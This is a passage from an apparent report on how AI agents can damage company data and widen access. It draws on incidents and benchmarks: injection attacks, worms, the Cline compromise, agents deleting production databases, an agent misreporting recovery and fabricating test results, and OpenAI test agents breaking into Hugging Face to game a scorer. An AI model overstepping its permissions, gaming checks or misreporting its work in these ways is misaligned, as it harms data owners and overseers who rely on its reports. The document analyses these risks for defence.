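The thefts show what an attacker can do with direct access to a chat product's credentials, which is the worst case that the NCSC asks companies to consider. They do not show that anyone could have hijacked Drift's chatbot, or that a hijacked chatbot could have reached the same records, since its tools may have allowed much less than the tokens did. The thefts also show the risk of storing many customers' credentials together. The intruder at Salesloft obtained tokens belonging to hundreds of organisations, whereas a hijacked conversation on one company's website would normally involve only that company's connections.

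### Why a data leak is permanent

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens. This cut off the intruder's access to Salesforce 12 days after the first known theft, but it did not recover the stolen data. The intruder had deleted some traces of the queries, but Larsen and colleagues found that the logs were intact, so a company could use them to investigate which records the intruder had taken.

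A company can cancel a stolen password or token, but not a customer's personal information. The Record's article also covers a breach at Wealthsimple, a Canadian investment company, which said that someone had accessed customers' dates of birth, government identity documents and Social Insurance numbers. Wealthsimple contained the incident within hours and no funds were stolen, but customers cannot change their dates of birth, and replacing an identity number is much harder than choosing a new password.

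A company can often reverse a change to its data. Suppose an attacker uses the retailer's third setup, which has write access, to delete all 200,000 customer records. If the retailer has a sound backup from an hour earlier, it can restore almost everything and then try to reconstruct the 500 or so orders that arrived after the backup. The retailer may still lose a day's sales.

In the second setup, an attacker with read-only access copies the same 200,000 records. The shop stays open and its database remains correct, but no backup can make the customers' addresses and order histories private again. The retailer can pay the attacker to delete the copy, but it cannot verify that the attacker has done so. Read access alone can therefore cause a larger permanent loss than write access if the data is sensitive and the retailer has working backups.

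## Altered records, deleted databases and control of infrastructure

Backups can undo a deletion only if they contain correct data and the agent cannot delete them too. Both conditions depend on what the agent can write to. An agent that can only add orders to a table cannot delete the backups, but one that controls the cloud account may be able to delete the database, its backups and the servers within seconds.

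### The ladder of write authority

Write access covers at least seven kinds of authority, though people often speak of it as one permission. They can be roughly ranked, from adding a record up to destroying the machines that hold it.

An agent that can only insert records cannot destroy existing ones, but other software can do harm by acting on the new records. If the retailer's warehouse ships every order marked as paid, a hijacked assistant could insert a false order and the goods could leave the same day. Staff can delete false orders once they identify them, but they may not get the goods back. An inserted record can also contain instructions that steer the agent in later sessions.

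Updating a database record replaces the old value. A single command can overwrite the delivery addresses of all 200,000 of a retailer's customers within seconds. To recover the old addresses, the retailer needs a backup or a log that recorded each value before the change.

Deleting records is just as fast. Some databases remove dependent records automatically, so deleting a customer may delete that customer's orders. A retailer that takes 500 orders an hour and has to restore a day-old backup could lose 12,000 orders, unless it can reconstruct them from payment records and confirmation emails.

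An agent with authority over the database's structure can drop a table, which removes its rows, its definition and the access rules attached to it in one command. In PostgreSQL, a developer can grant permission to delete rows without granting permission to drop the table. Railway, a company that hosts applications and databases, recommends point-in-time recovery for a dropped table in its guide *Back Up and Restore Postgres*. The host continuously archives the database's log of changes and can replay it up to the moment before the command. According to Railway's *Point in time recovery*, the restored data goes into a new database service, and the customer can choose only a moment within the range that the archive covers. The customer must have turned the archive on before the damage.

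A hijacked agent could use a single command to open the customer table to an outsider or lock out the company's administrators. This may not damage any data at first, but restoring the database does not necessarily cancel the new permissions, because many systems keep accounts and passwords elsewhere. Staff have to find and revoke each new permission, replace the credentials, and assume that outsiders have copied whatever they could read in the meantime.

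An agent that can run code can use any file, network connection or stored password available to the account it runs under, not just the functions its developer chose for it. Amazon Web Services' *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledges that a malicious file could lead two of the company's coding assistants to execute certain commands without asking the user for confirmation, although the user had to have a chat session open and access the file intentionally. After such an attack, the safe course is to rebuild the machine from a clean copy and replace every credential it held, because deleting the malicious file would not undo any changes the commands made to other files.

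An agent with the highest level of access can create and destroy servers, disks and backups. It can delete a database by deleting the disk that stores it, and the database's own permissions do not prevent this. Recovery then depends on copies that the agent's credentials could not access, or on help from the hosting company. The agent can also start servers for the attacker's use at the company's expense.

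### Silent alteration

Deleting a customer table stops the retailer's website, so staff notice within minutes. If an attacker changes only a few records, the website keeps working and the damage can grow until someone notices.

Suppose a retailer's hijacked assistant replaces the saved delivery addresses of 2,000 customers, 1 per cent of its customers, and they don't check the address when they order. The retailer takes 12,000 orders a day, so about 120 parcels a day go to the wrong place. Staff may well blame the courier. If the average order is worth £40, the retailer loses £4,800 of goods a day, or £144,000 in 30 days. An attacker who deleted the whole database and closed the shop for four hours would interrupt 2,000 orders worth £80,000, and many of those customers would come back later.

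With these invented figures, the alteration costs more than the deletion only if staff take longer than about 17 days to discover it. Which attack costs more therefore depends on the detection time, which is the time between the first harmful action and its discovery.

False data also leads people to make bad decisions. After a rise in missing parcels, the retailer might drop a reliable courier or refuse refunds to honest customers it suspects of fraud. Correcting the addresses later does not reverse those decisions.

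Meanwhile, the false addresses enter the backups. If the retailer keeps each backup for 14 days, by day 30 every copy it holds contains them. Even if an older, clean copy survives somewhere, restoring it over the live database would erase 360,000 more recent orders. Staff would have to load the old copy separately and compare the addresses, and some of the differences would come from customers who had really moved. Staff could pick out the attacker's changes only if a log showed which conversation had led to each change. The database's own log might show only the assistant's credential, which the assistant had also used for legitimate changes.

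The best-known cases of agents damaging company data involve deletion. This may be because attackers rarely try to alter data secretly, or because companies often fail to notice when they do.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS is a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle records for car rental businesses.

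The next day, the company's founder, Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing. When a credential did not match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway stores a customer's data. To do this it needed an API token, a key that lets software send commands to Railway, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete volumes. According to Crane, the agent deleted the production database in nine seconds with a single request, which Railway's software carried out without asking for confirmation.

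The agent used a token to delete a volume, although nobody had asked it to delete anything and no attacker was involved. An attacker who hijacked the agent could have used that token to do the same.

Crane then asked the agent why it had done this, and it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. This reply, which Crane calls a confession, fits the known facts but is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, because the model generated it afterwards. The reply also cited a rule against destructive commands, which Crane says is consistent with Cursor's standing instructions and his project's own rules. Those rules were only text in the agent's context, and Railway's software did not enforce them. Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper Security, called the incident "an access control failure" in ITPro's *Nine seconds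 was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*.

Crane complained that Railway offered no way to limit a token's access and that every token therefore had complete control. Railway's reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, or to one project and environment. The token in this case had access to the whole account, the broadest level available. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious.

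A narrower token might not have saved the database. Railway's levels limit only where a token works, and Crane also wanted to limit what it could do. Managing the live service's domains presumably required access to the production project, and even a token restricted to that project might have been able to delete its volume.

PocketOS lost access to its backups along with the database. Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself, and Crane quotes its documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". PocketOS restored its service from its most recent other copy, which was three months old.

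The deletion happened on a Friday, and on Saturday morning people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and the records of Stripe, a payment company. The restored database was an old copy that lacked recent customers, but Stripe still had their records and went on billing them. Crane expected reconciling the two sets of records to take weeks.

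### How PocketOS got its data back

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether the database was recoverable. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that months of data were gone, which was the situation when Crane wrote his account. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the recovery as "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back. The data was therefore missing for about three days, and the rental businesses spent the Saturday without their bookings.

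Railway had copies that Crane did not know about. Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site for events such as hardware failure, even for customers who have not set up backups. The agent's request had set off a cascading delete, which made the ordinary backups look unavailable to the customer. Abdelwahab does not say which copy Railway used for the recovery.

Other Railway customers fared worse. One lost a database volume on 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS deletion. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told the customer that the API command deleted volumes immediately and permanently.

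In May a children's science education business lost its bookings, customer data and financial records when a command dropped its database's main schema, the container for its tables. The business pointed to the PocketOS recovery and asked for the same help. According to the accepted answer in docrocket-mad's *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, Railway's safeguards covered deleting a disk volume but not a valid command inside a working database. The business had to try to rebuild the data from the database's log of changes. Dropping a schema requires less authority than deleting a volume, but in this case it was harder to reverse, so a company can't judge how recoverable an action is from its place on the ladder alone.

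After the PocketOS incident, Railway changed its API. Abdelwahab writes that customers can now undo any deletion for 48 hours, as they already could for deletions made through the dashboard. A reply in sungkhum's *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* confirms the change for volumes. In shawn-gay's *Postgres DB Recovery* (2026), Railway's support bot told another customer in May that an emailed link could restore a deleted volume within 48 hours.

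In June, a customer who was clearing out empty projects with Railway's command-line tool accidentally deleted a live one. The support reply in whoszsubham's *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres* (2026) says that deletions through the command line or the API are still immediate and permanent. The reply might have described the old rule by mistake, but Railway's staff had found the volume already marked as deleted and could not restore it themselves. It seems more likely that the April change applied to deleting a single volume but not a whole project.

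An agent can also increase the damage by giving a false answer about recovery. In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a platform for building software with AI, deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, even though he had told it to make no more changes without permission. The database held records on 1,206 executives and over 1,196 companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze and deletes entire company*. The agent told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but he recovered the data manually, as Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

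Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said the company had begun automatically separating development databases from production ones. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page adds that the agent reportedly fabricated test results and data. These can be harder to spot than an empty database. As at PocketOS, no attacker was involved.

### Attacks designed to delete data

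Also in July 2025, an attacker tried to make the Amazon Q coding assistant delete its users' data. The attack targeted the assistant's extension for Visual Studio Code, a code editor. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the system that built the extension held a GitHub token with overly broad permissions. The attacker used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public source code, including a prompt instructing the assistant to delete files and cloud resources. AWS's release process automatically included the malicious code in version 1.84.0.

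The change entered the source code on 13 July and reached users on 17 July, six days before security researchers warned about it, according to Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands*. AWS replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0.

AWS's first public statement, quoted by SC Media, mentioned only that "a potentially unapproved code modification was attempted". In an updated bulletin, AWS acknowledged that it had distributed the malicious code to users, but said that a syntax error had prevented the code from running, so it changed no services or customer environments. AWS also said that no customers had lost data, according to McLaughlin's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool*.

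The attacker claimed to have made the code defective on purpose, as a warning about Amazon's security. This is hard to verify, but AWS also said the code did not work, so the incident provides no evidence about whether the assistant would have obeyed the prompt. It does show that an attacker could send a malicious prompt to everyone who installs an update, whereas a poisoned web page affects only the agents that happen to read it. If the assistant had obeyed, the damage on each machine would have depended on the developer's credentials, ranging from a few local files to a company's cloud account.

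In a controlled 2026 test by the security vendor Eve Security, a coding agent carried out a planted instruction to delete data. Migdal (2026) describes the test in *We Asked an AI Agent to Close a Linear Ticket*, which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, republished in August. A developer asked the agent, Cursor, to make the fix described in a ticket on Linear, a project-tracking service. Cursor read the ticket and loaded a "skill", a file of reusable instructions meant to standardise how it handles tickets. The skill contained an instruction to drop a table of insurance claims. Cursor had a database connection with permission to do this, and it deleted the table after a few tool calls.

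Reading a ticket, loading a skill and opening a database connection are normal steps for a coding agent. Migdal recommends that companies vet skills as carefully as other outside software.

The destructive instruction was in the skill, although the title suggests that closing a ticket was enough to lose the table. An attacker would have to tamper with an existing skill or get a developer to install a malicious one, which is harder than submitting a support ticket. The test involved no real company's data, and Migdal gives no success rate. The article also recommends security software that sits between agents and databases, so its publisher had a commercial reason to make the danger look large. The demonstration is still good evidence that one planted line can destroy a table when nothing checks the agent's commands.

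### NetInjectBench

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, July 2026) measured how often injected text leads agents that help run computer networks to take unsafe actions. It gave each agent an ordinary task, such as investigating lost connections, and a document it might consult, such as a ticket, a log or a chat message. The agent then chose one of six simulated tools. Three read performance data, logs or written procedures, and a fourth opened an incident ticket. The other two were more dangerous, since one revealed the network's internal layout and the other changed its configuration.

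In 80 of the benchmark's 130 scenarios, the document contains an injection. Half of the injections are crude orders to ignore the rules, and the other half are more plausible claims, for example that a manager has approved a change or that an emergency requires one. Another 40 scenarios contain no attack, and in the last 10 the configuration change has genuine approval. The researchers ran every scenario on three small models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

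Without any defence, the agents chose an unsafe action in 198 of 240 attack runs, or 82.5 per cent. Of these actions, 186 were configuration changes and 12 were requests for the network's layout. Crude attacks worked 67.5 per cent of the time and plausible ones 97.5 per cent. Llama chose an unsafe action in about 59 per cent of its attack runs and Qwen in 96 per cent.

The researchers then compared several defences. The table shows, by type of risk, the share of attack runs that ended in an unsafe action for an undefended agent and for three of the defences. The first warns the agent in its prompt that documents are untrusted. The second blocks the configuration tool completely. The third, a "policy gate", is ordinary software that checks each dangerous call against records the attacker can't edit.

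| Type of risk | No defence | Warning in the prompt | Configuration tool blocked | Policy gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe configuration change | 80.0% | 25.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Premature configuration change | 83.3% | 24.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsafe routing change | 77.8% | 14.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsafe change to access rules | 83.3% | 23.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Unauthorised service change | 85.7% | 21.4% | 0% | 0% |
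| Unsafe dismissal of a security alert | 79.2% | 25.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Bypass of the approval process | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Exposure of sensitive information | 100% | 91.7% | 100% | 0% |

Undefended agents complied with 80 per cent of the attacks that sought an unsafe configuration change. Blocking the configuration tool stopped every attack that depended on it, but the agents could still read the network's layout with another tool. They exposed the layout in all 12 runs that tested for this. That is a small sample, but with any model, blocking one tool doesn't limit what an agent can do with the others.

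Warnings in the prompt helped some models much more than others. They reduced Llama's rate of unsafe actions to under 4 per cent but left Qwen's at 64 per cent. A company that changes the model behind its agent can't assume the same warning will still work.

Blocking the configuration tool also stopped all 30 runs in which the change had genuine approval, so the agent could not do part of its job. The policy gate allowed all 30 because the approval record matched the tool, the device and the exact change, and the change fell within the agreed maintenance period. A claim of approval in a ticket did not affect the gate's decision.

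These percentages are a poor guide to how often attacks would succeed against current commercial agents. The three models are small and were introduced in papers from 2023 and 2024. The researchers wrote the scenarios themselves, ran each one once per model under each defence, and scored only the agent's first action. A real agent might read a harmless log first and encounter the injection later. The benchmark also counts every unsafe change as one failure, whether it would have disconnected one office or an entire company.

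The policy gate allowed no unsafe actions in 240 runs, but with a sample of that size, the true rate could be as high as 1.6 per cent, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval. More importantly, the researchers assumed that an attacker could write to tickets and chat messages but not to the approval records. Many companies keep those records in another database, and an agent with write access to it could approve its own changes.

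## How a hijacked agent gains further access

An agent that can edit its own approval records can obtain permissions that nobody meant to give it. More often, an attacker gains wider access by using one set of permissions to get another. Suppose a developer at the retailer once saved a key to the company's cloud account in a table of the customer database. An attacker who hijacks the assistant, which the retailer thinks can only read and change records, could read the key and use it to take control of the servers and backups.

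### Two meanings of privilege escalation

In computer security, privilege escalation means gaining authority that a user or program did not have before. For example, an ordinary account might gain an administrator's rights, or a program confined to one folder might become able to read the whole disk.

Some prompt injection researchers use the same term for jailbreaking, or getting a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. A jailbroken model may follow orders it would otherwise have rejected, but its credentials still give it access to the same systems as before.

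A jailbreak and a gain in access can each happen without the other. DPD's chatbot broke its rule against swearing but gained no further access. The PocketOS agent gained access through a token it found, although nobody had tried to jailbreak it. A jailbreak helps an attacker if the model would otherwise refuse to use a key it finds, but training a model to refuse more often does not change which systems the key gives access to.

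### The seven stages of promptware

"Promptware" is malicious text that works through a language model much as malware works through an operating system. The researchers who proposed the term argue that injections have developed from single tricks into attacks with several steps. They arrange these steps in a "kill chain", a military term that security teams use for the stages of an attack, because a defender may be able to interrupt any of them.

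1. Initial access: the attacker's text reaches the model, for example in an email or a web page.
2. Privilege escalation: the text overcomes the model's training, which is the jailbreaking sense of the term.
3. Reconnaissance: the hijacked model finds out which files, tools and other agents it can use.
4. Persistence: the instructions survive the session, for instance in long-term memory.
5. Command and control: the attacker sends new instructions to a system that is already hijacked.
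6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, users or programs.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker achieves the theft, payment, deletion or other harm they wanted.

An attack can skip stages. For example, an attacker who knows the target product well can write the instructions in advance, without reconnaissance. But command and control depends on persistence, because the system must still be hijacked when the attacker sends the next instruction.

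The researchers applied this scheme to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026.

| Period | Attacks reviewed | Four or more stages | Included lateral movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 | 8 |
| Total | 36 | 22 | 11 |

The researchers' summary gives a more cautious total of "at least twenty-one". The figure of 15 covers only attacks since the start of 2025. Nine attacks reached five stages, and none went further.

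The number of stages in an attack is a poor guide to the damage. Every attack on the list has a way in and a harmful result, and 33 of the 36 also override the model's rules or controls in some way, so most need only one more stage to reach four. EchoLeak has four because an email waiting in a mailbox counts as persistence, but it had no known victims. An attack on the coding agent Devin has only three, although it ended with the attacker's own program running on the agent's machine.

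The increase over time is also hard to interpret because most of the entries are demonstrations, and researchers have a reason to look for attacks more elaborate than those already published. The list is good evidence that injections can get through these stages in commercial products, but it does not show how often criminals use such attacks.

### From a limited agent to a wider compromise

The most direct way to gain further access is to find a credential within the agent's reach. Developers leave keys in settings files, database tables and old support tickets. An agent that can search those places can find the keys, and it can use them if it can also run commands. The agent at PocketOS found its token this way, and the Supabase demonstration also ended with stolen keys. In AgentFlayer, a demonstration from August 2025, a ticket in the project-tracking service Jira led Cursor to leak credentials.

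An attacker who has copied a key also no longer needs the agent. Until then, the attacker depends on a model that may ignore the next instruction, and the company can stop the attack by switching the agent off. With the key, the attacker can work from another computer until someone cancels the key, even if the agent is off.

The agent's account may have more rights than its task needs. Using them isn't strictly privilege escalation, because the company granted them, but the harm is the same if staff didn't know the agent had them. An agent that can create accounts or edit permissions can also give an attacker almost any access that it lacks itself.

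An attacker can also gain access through a second agent that trusts the first one's output, as in the invoice case that Surapani and colleagues constructed. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that agent software could make text from an untrusted file look like an instruction from the user or operator. Attacks exploiting this achieved all 13 of their goals on all six coding agents tested when the agents could act without restriction.

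Agents that write or release software can affect everyone who installs it. In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits showed that an injection could make GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, add a backdoor (a hidden way into a program) that passed human code review. The attacker then gains whatever access the program has on each user's machine, including access that the company that wrote it may never have had.

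A text-only chatbot has no files to search for credentials, no tool for using them, no account with excessive rights, and no way to publish software. It may reveal a key left in its standing instructions, but the attacker has to use the key themselves.

A text-only chatbot can still influence another agent that reads its output. Suppose the retailer adds an agent that reads each day's conversations with its text-only assistant and issues refunds. An attacker can plant instructions for the refund agent in an ordinary chat. The assistant's permissions have not changed, and a review of the assistant alone would not reveal the danger.

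### Spread between agents

A hijacked agent can pass the attacker's instructions to other agents, and each agent that follows them can pass them on again. A program that copies itself this way is called a worm. In March 2024, researchers demonstrated one, Morris II, on email assistants. A malicious email made an assistant copy the attacker's instructions into its outgoing mail, where other people's assistants would read them. The worm also leaked data and sent spam.

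Whether such a worm keeps growing depends on how many new hijackings each hijacking causes. If each hijacked assistant sends the text to *k* others and a share *p* of those obey it and pass it on, each hijacking causes *R* = *k* × *p* more on average. After *g* rounds, the expected total is 1 + *R* + *R*² + … + *R*^*g* hijackings.

As a hypothetical example, suppose each hijacked assistant writes to 20 others and one in ten obeys. Each then hijacks two more on average, so *R* is 2, and one hijacked assistant grows to an expected total of 63 after five rounds. If a filter reduces the share that obey to one in 40, *R* falls to 0.5, and the expected total stays below 2 no matter how many rounds follow. A filter too weak to protect a single company from repeated attempts could therefore still stop a worm. Real growth would slow as assistants began writing to others that the worm had already reached.

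Coding assistants can spread instructions through the code they edit. AgentHopper, a demonstration worm from December 2025, stored its instructions in code repositories and used the same repositories to carry them from one assistant to another. Developers often copy and share repositories, so the worm needed no separate way to send its instructions. Some assistants also automatically load configuration files from repositories, so an instruction in one of those files can take effect again in later sessions.

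A worm can spread from one kind of software to another. In IdentityMesh, a demonstration from August 2025, text in a GitHub issue led Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in assistant, to take data from the user's Gmail account. GitHub and Gmail were not connected to each other, but the user was logged in to both, so the assistant could act in each.

### The Cline compromise

In February 2026 somebody published an unauthorised version of a tool from Cline, an open-source coding agent. The attack probably began with another agent, which Cline's developers had set up on 21 December 2025 to answer issues, the bug reports and requests that people post on the project's GitHub page. This second agent ran on Anthropic's Claude, and anyone with a GitHub account could give it text to read by opening an issue.

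According to *Post-mortem*, the company's own account (Rizwan, 2026), this agent could read Cline's code and reply to issues but could not change the code. It could also run commands on the temporary machine that hosted it. Its workflow shared a store of reusable files with a separate job that released a test version of Cline every night and held the publishing keys. An attacker who controlled the issue agent could therefore tamper with files that the release job would later rely on.

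Security researcher Adnan Khan found that the keys for Cline's test versions could also publish the versions that most people used (*Clinejection*, adnanthekhan, 2026). Two of the marketplaces tied each key to the publisher, not to a particular product. On npm, a public registry of JavaScript software, Cline used the same package for both versions.

The issue agent's GitHub permissions would have looked fairly harmless on a list. The danger came from its ability to run commands and from a store of files that nobody had thought of as part of its access. Consistent with the NCSC's worst-case rule, Rizwan concluded after the incident that giving a model command-line access while it reads strangers' text amounts to giving every GitHub user that access.

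Khan reported the weakness privately on 1 January and tried several more times to reach Cline before publishing it on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys, but its staff deleted the wrong npm key and left the exposed one active. They checked a management page that showed no active keys, but it did not list the exposed one.

On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to hold Cline keys that still worked. Khan forwarded the warning, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked all its old keys. But one still worked, and on 17 February someone used it to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. Cline released a corrected version about eight hours later and revoked that key.

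The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, according to *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Some of these may have been made by automated systems. The altered version installed OpenClaw, another open-source agent, and otherwise matched the previous release. Rizwan reports that nobody accessed user data and that Cline's extensions for code editors were unaffected.

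The impact was small mostly because of what the intruder chose to publish. With the same key, the intruder could have published a program that stole passwords from every machine that installed it. The key for Cline's Visual Studio Code extension was vulnerable to the same attack until 9 February, and Cline had recently announced five million installations. An extension runs with the developer's permissions, so a malicious update could have exposed source code and credentials at many other companies.

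The unauthorised release certainly happened, and prompt injection is the most likely cause, but nobody has proved that the key thief got in through the issue agent. In a copy of Cline's repository, Khan got the agent to run injected commands in every attempt. Khan also found signs that somebody had tampered with the stored files between 31 January and 3 February. But the post describes the intruder's first step as unclear and the issue agent only as "the most obvious path". Rizwan explains how the agent could have exposed the keys but cites no record of the malicious issue.

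### Malicious add-ons for OpenClaw

Installing OpenClaw without the user's consent seems to have posed some security risk, because the agent can have extensive access to the computer, though Rizwan calls it a legitimate project whose installation posed none. OpenClaw would still need some setup before it could act on a user's accounts, so installing it did much less harm than installing password-stealing malware would have.

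OpenClaw began in November 2025 as a weekend project by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. People send it tasks through messaging services such as WhatsApp, and it carries them out by running commands and using files on their computer. Users can extend it with skills from a marketplace called ClawHub. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ClawHub did not require code review for submitted skills.

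An initial audit by the company Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or about 12 per cent. The number of malicious skills found rose to 1,184 as the investigation widened, but this later figure comes without the number of skills examined, so the malicious share can't be calculated. Li and colleagues take both figures from other reports.

An attacker can publish a skill on a marketplace and let users install it deliberately, instead of having to plant a hidden instruction where someone else's agent will read it. Once the skill is installed, the attacker may be able to use everything the agent can access. The attacker does not need to know the victim, because the marketplace distributes the skill to anyone who wants it.

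The audit's figures are counts of listings, so they don't show how many victims there were. One popular malicious skill could have affected thousands of computers, but a skill that nobody installed did no damage. The audit shows that attackers took the marketplace seriously as a way to reach agents, but it is weak evidence of how much they stole.

### OpenAI's test agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No outsider had hijacked the agents. They were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether models can find and exploit software weaknesses, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its public products. The agents went beyond their task by looking for ways to cheat, and some had gained access to the internet.

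METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 joined the attack. In their written reasoning, agents most often said they wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Others wanted credentials or solutions to particular tasks. An unreleased research model did most of the work, and GPT-5.6 Sol did roughly 5 per cent.

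The attack began on 10 July, when an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the message board, according to OpenAI's technical report. The next day, an agent uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face server disclose its production credentials. Other agents repeated the technique, and later that day one of them ran commands on the server. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one server process to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

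OpenAI lists what they reached:

- Servers: the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, and took full control of at least one underlying machine.
- Clusters: they gained administrator-level access to one group of servers and started a highly privileged program in another.
- Credentials: they collected keys to Hugging Face's private network, several cloud environments, code repositories and internal messaging service.
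- Code and data: they downloaded four private code repositories and some private datasets, including a 731-megabyte file from a user's account.

For the 731-megabyte file, an agent used a token it had forged with Hugging Face's signing material. This is worse than stealing a single token, because an attacker with the signing material can make new tokens until the company replaces that material.

How far an agent got also depended on what its credential allowed. Two agents broke into the same kind of server but obtained different credentials. One, a GPT-5.6 agent, got a temporary credential for a production machine. The agent could read information about that machine, but the cluster rejected its broader requests. The other agent had a server's service-account token, which let it read a secret belonging to the tool that managed access to Hugging Face's clusters. With that secret, it could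 list about 54 destinations.

On 13 July agents changed a private source-code repository and opened a draft proposal to add their changes to the main code. The changes were never added, and no release followed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found that the company's published software was clean and found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The agents therefore came close to the kind of access the Cline intruder used, but did not distribute altered software to Hugging Face's users.

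The agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account (Fortune, 2026). An attacker with the same access might have deleted data or demanded a ransom.

The list of systems and credentials is based on the two companies' accounts. METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI to examine only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, so they did not investigate the extent of the break-in. The companies' evidence matches on one important point. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response.

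The incident is good evidence of what capable agents can do once they have a few credentials, but weaker evidence about ordinary commercial agents. OpenAI later found that the standard ChatGPT software and instructions could reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the same test by more than a hundredfold. That result is about agents that overstep on their own, so it does not show how the same software would perform if an attacker were giving the orders.

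### The cost of containing the breach

Hugging Face had to respond before it knew who was behind the attack. It closed the weaknesses in its dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. As a precaution, it also began replacing other secrets and advised its users to replace their access tokens. It hired outside investigators and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Its 16 July disclosure does not include the financial cost.

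Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes an account of how Hugging Face later recovered a log of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The company used AI agents to analyse the log. It first tried commercial models, but they refused to process the attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

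At that stage, Hugging Face could not tell whether the attacker had jailbroken a commercial model or was using an unrestricted one. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Knowing the models' origin helped explain the attack, but Hugging Face needed much the same repairs either way.

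OpenAI also had to clean up its own systems. It noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, eight days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and linked it to those commands the next day. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff shut down six programs that agents had started, disabled 311 repositories used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI also began fully rebuilding the compromised cluster, its database and its storage.

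By 23 July the company reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, although it found one more version running on 29 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it.

On 19 July, in a separate intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure, agents in another test found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage. They used these to create a new administrator credential, two weeks after OpenAI had taken the first compromised system offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

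## What remains after the session ends

A text-only chatbot leaves behind nothing like the signing keys that OpenAI's test agents left, which later agents could use. The model does not change during a conversation, so injected text affects it only while that text is in the context. When one of the retailer's customers closes the chat and opens a new one, the hijacking ends because the new context does not contain the attacker's words.

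Some effects of a hijacked chat can outlast it. If the retailer saves old chats and the customer reopens the hijacked one, the injected text comes back with it. A poisoned comment under a help page also keeps working until somebody deletes it. Closing the chat doesn't help a customer who has already phoned a fraudster. But the retailer has nothing to clean up in the assistant itself.

An attacker's influence persists only if the hijacked system stores something that a later session or another program will use.

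### Seven places where influence can survive

The table lists the main places where a hijacked system can leave something behind. The last column shows whether it needs write access to the company's data or settings to do so.

| Place | Who it reaches next | What removes it | Only with write access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | The same user in later sessions, or every user of a shared memory | Deleting the entry and any later entries that repeat it | No, the assistant's own memory feature is enough |
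| Document store that the model searches | Anyone whose question brings up the document | Deleting the document and its copy in the search index | No, if outsiders can add documents |
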